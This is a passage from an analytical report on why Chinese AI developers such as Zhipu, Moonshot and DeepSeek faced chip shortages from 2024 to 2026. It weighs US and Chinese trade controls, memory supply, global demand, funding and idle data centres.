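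Memory is the other limit. To generate text quickly, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Huawei ships its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it. If some of it comes from a stockpile, AI chip production could fall when the stockpile runs out.

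China's memory makers are doing very well outside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the largest, CXMT. This suggests that HBM production is limited more by technology and equipment than by a lack of money or customers. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027, but better designs don't help much if factories can't make enough of the chips.

No one can calculate how many more chips China would make without the controls. The number depends on Huawei's yields, its memory stocks and how much of TSMC's capacity it could have bought. Even with every machine they wanted, Chinese factories might have needed years to catch up. But the controls are surely a large part of why Huawei can't meet demand six years after it lost access to TSMC.

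### Waiting in the same queue as everyone else

Even without legal restrictions, a Chinese company would have had to wait for chips. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer, so Nvidia was reserving as much manufacturing capacity as it could. Its data centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips on the licence applications would have cost $102 billion, nearly as much as that quarter's revenue.

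Nvidia could not have supplied that many H200s without making other customers wait. The H200 is an older product, which helps a little, but its memory comes from the same few companies that supply memory for the newest chips.

The worst shortage at Anthropic, an American developer, lasted one to two months, while Zhipu had trouble for at least seven. If the worldwide queue for chips delayed both companies equally, it would explain, very roughly, between an eighth and a quarter of Zhipu's trouble. But Anthropic also had more money and better luck, so a company without those advantages might have waited longer in any country.

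### What the start-ups could afford

Renting 10,000 chips at $2 to $4 per chip-hour costs between $175 million and $350 million a year. Zhipu's entire revenue for the first half of 2025 would have covered about 3,000 chips for those six months at the lower price. Unless investors were willing to pay the difference, a lack of money limited Zhipu more than a lack of chips at that time.

By the summer of 2026, money was less of a problem for the best-known start-ups. Cunningham notes that Moonshot's latest funding round had grown to $3.5 billion. That would be enough to rent 100,000 chips for one to two years. But Moonshot was completing the round at about the time it ran short of capacity for Kimi K3, so it may not have had the money when it needed to order machines. DeepSeek raised much more, but Liang doubted he could find enough chips to spend it on.

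For the large internet groups, spending and supply are hard to separate, since Tencent blamed its low spending on the supply of chips. The applications for H200s suggest that these companies would have spent much more if both governments had let them. But Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for AI, which limits how many chips even a rich company can use profitably.

### Idle data centres

The best argument against a chip shortage is that many new Chinese data centres were idle. TechRadar, citing a 2025 MIT Technology Review report, says Chinese companies and local governments announced more than 500 data centre projects and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. Local media reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Some operators sold their chips, and others gave away vouchers for computing time.

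Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the monthly rent for a server with H100s also dropped, from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan. Assuming eight chips per server, that is about $4.30 to $1.80 per chip-hour. The H100 is an excellent chip, so the glut included good hardware. If the figures are right, a company that wanted a few hundred good chips in China around the end of 2024 could probably have rented them cheaply.

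The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's finding that private companies used less than 5% of the capacity of their CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. This often-quoted figure is less relevant because it doesn't cover AI chips.

Chips can sit idle during a shortage because a large model needs many suitable chips in one place. Ten data centres with 12 idle servers each have 960 idle chips in total, but none has enough idle servers for one of the 18-server blocks DeepSeek uses to write answers. Weaker chips make this worse because a model needs more of them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so it needs at least 22 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model, before storing any user's data.

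Cunningham explains that developers also can't combine chips from different Chinese makers into one training cluster, because the chips use different software, network connections and number formats. This is less of an obstacle to serving users, because each data centre can run its own copy of a model on its own type of chip. Someone still has to adapt the model to each type, as Zhipu found with GLM-5, which is only worth the effort if the data centre is reasonably large.

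Many of the idle centres are in western China, where electricity is cheap, and TechRadar reports complaints that they respond too slowly. Distance alone adds little to a chatbot's delay. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through a cable and back, while DeepSeek's fast new machines take about 300 milliseconds to begin an answer. Poor network connections are a more likely problem, and operators can fix those. Sixth Tone argued that companies could refit the centres for new uses.

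Some computing capacity was still idle in 2026. In January, an academic told a state newspaper that some centres were making little use of their chips, and in May The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* described many data centres as idle and blamed speculative building and fragmented infrastructure. Neither gave a national figure for AI chips. Chinese cloud prices rose in April, which suggests that little good, well-connected computing was still available for $1.80 an hour. The idle centres are therefore strong evidence against a shortage in 2024 and early 2025, but much weaker evidence against one in 2026, when agents had increased demand and the remaining idle chips were probably the ones least useful to developers.

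### How much each cause could explain

The causes overlap, so their shares don't add up to 100%. For example, a start-up may lack the money for a chip that the US would also have stopped it from buying and China would have stopped it from importing.

| Cause | What it could plausibly explain | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip sales | Nearly all of the lost H20 sales from April to July 2025; a third to three quarters of the H200 shortfall in 2026 | How many of the requested chips companies would really have bought |
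| Beijing's limits on purchases | Most of the lost H20 sales in late 2025; at most a quarter to two thirds of the H200 shortfall | How many imports Beijing refused, and how many chips were late for other reasons |
| Low Chinese output, partly due to controls on equipment and memory | Possibly as much as the missing imports, but no reliable share | Huawei's shipments, yields and memory stocks |
| Worldwide shortage | Perhaps an eighth to a quarter, from one crude comparison | How long Chinese buyers would have waited without controls |
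| Lack of money | Much of it for Zhipu in 2025; little for DeepSeek since mid-2026 | What prices suppliers offered the start-ups |

US policy as a whole probably accounts for more than half of the national shortage of good chips, because it limits both imports and what Chinese factories can make. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it could be wrong if smuggling and overseas rental replaced most of the chips that the controls kept out. The effect also differs between companies. In early 2026, more money might have helped Zhipu nearly as much as a change in the law, since the company could have outbid others for machines already in China.
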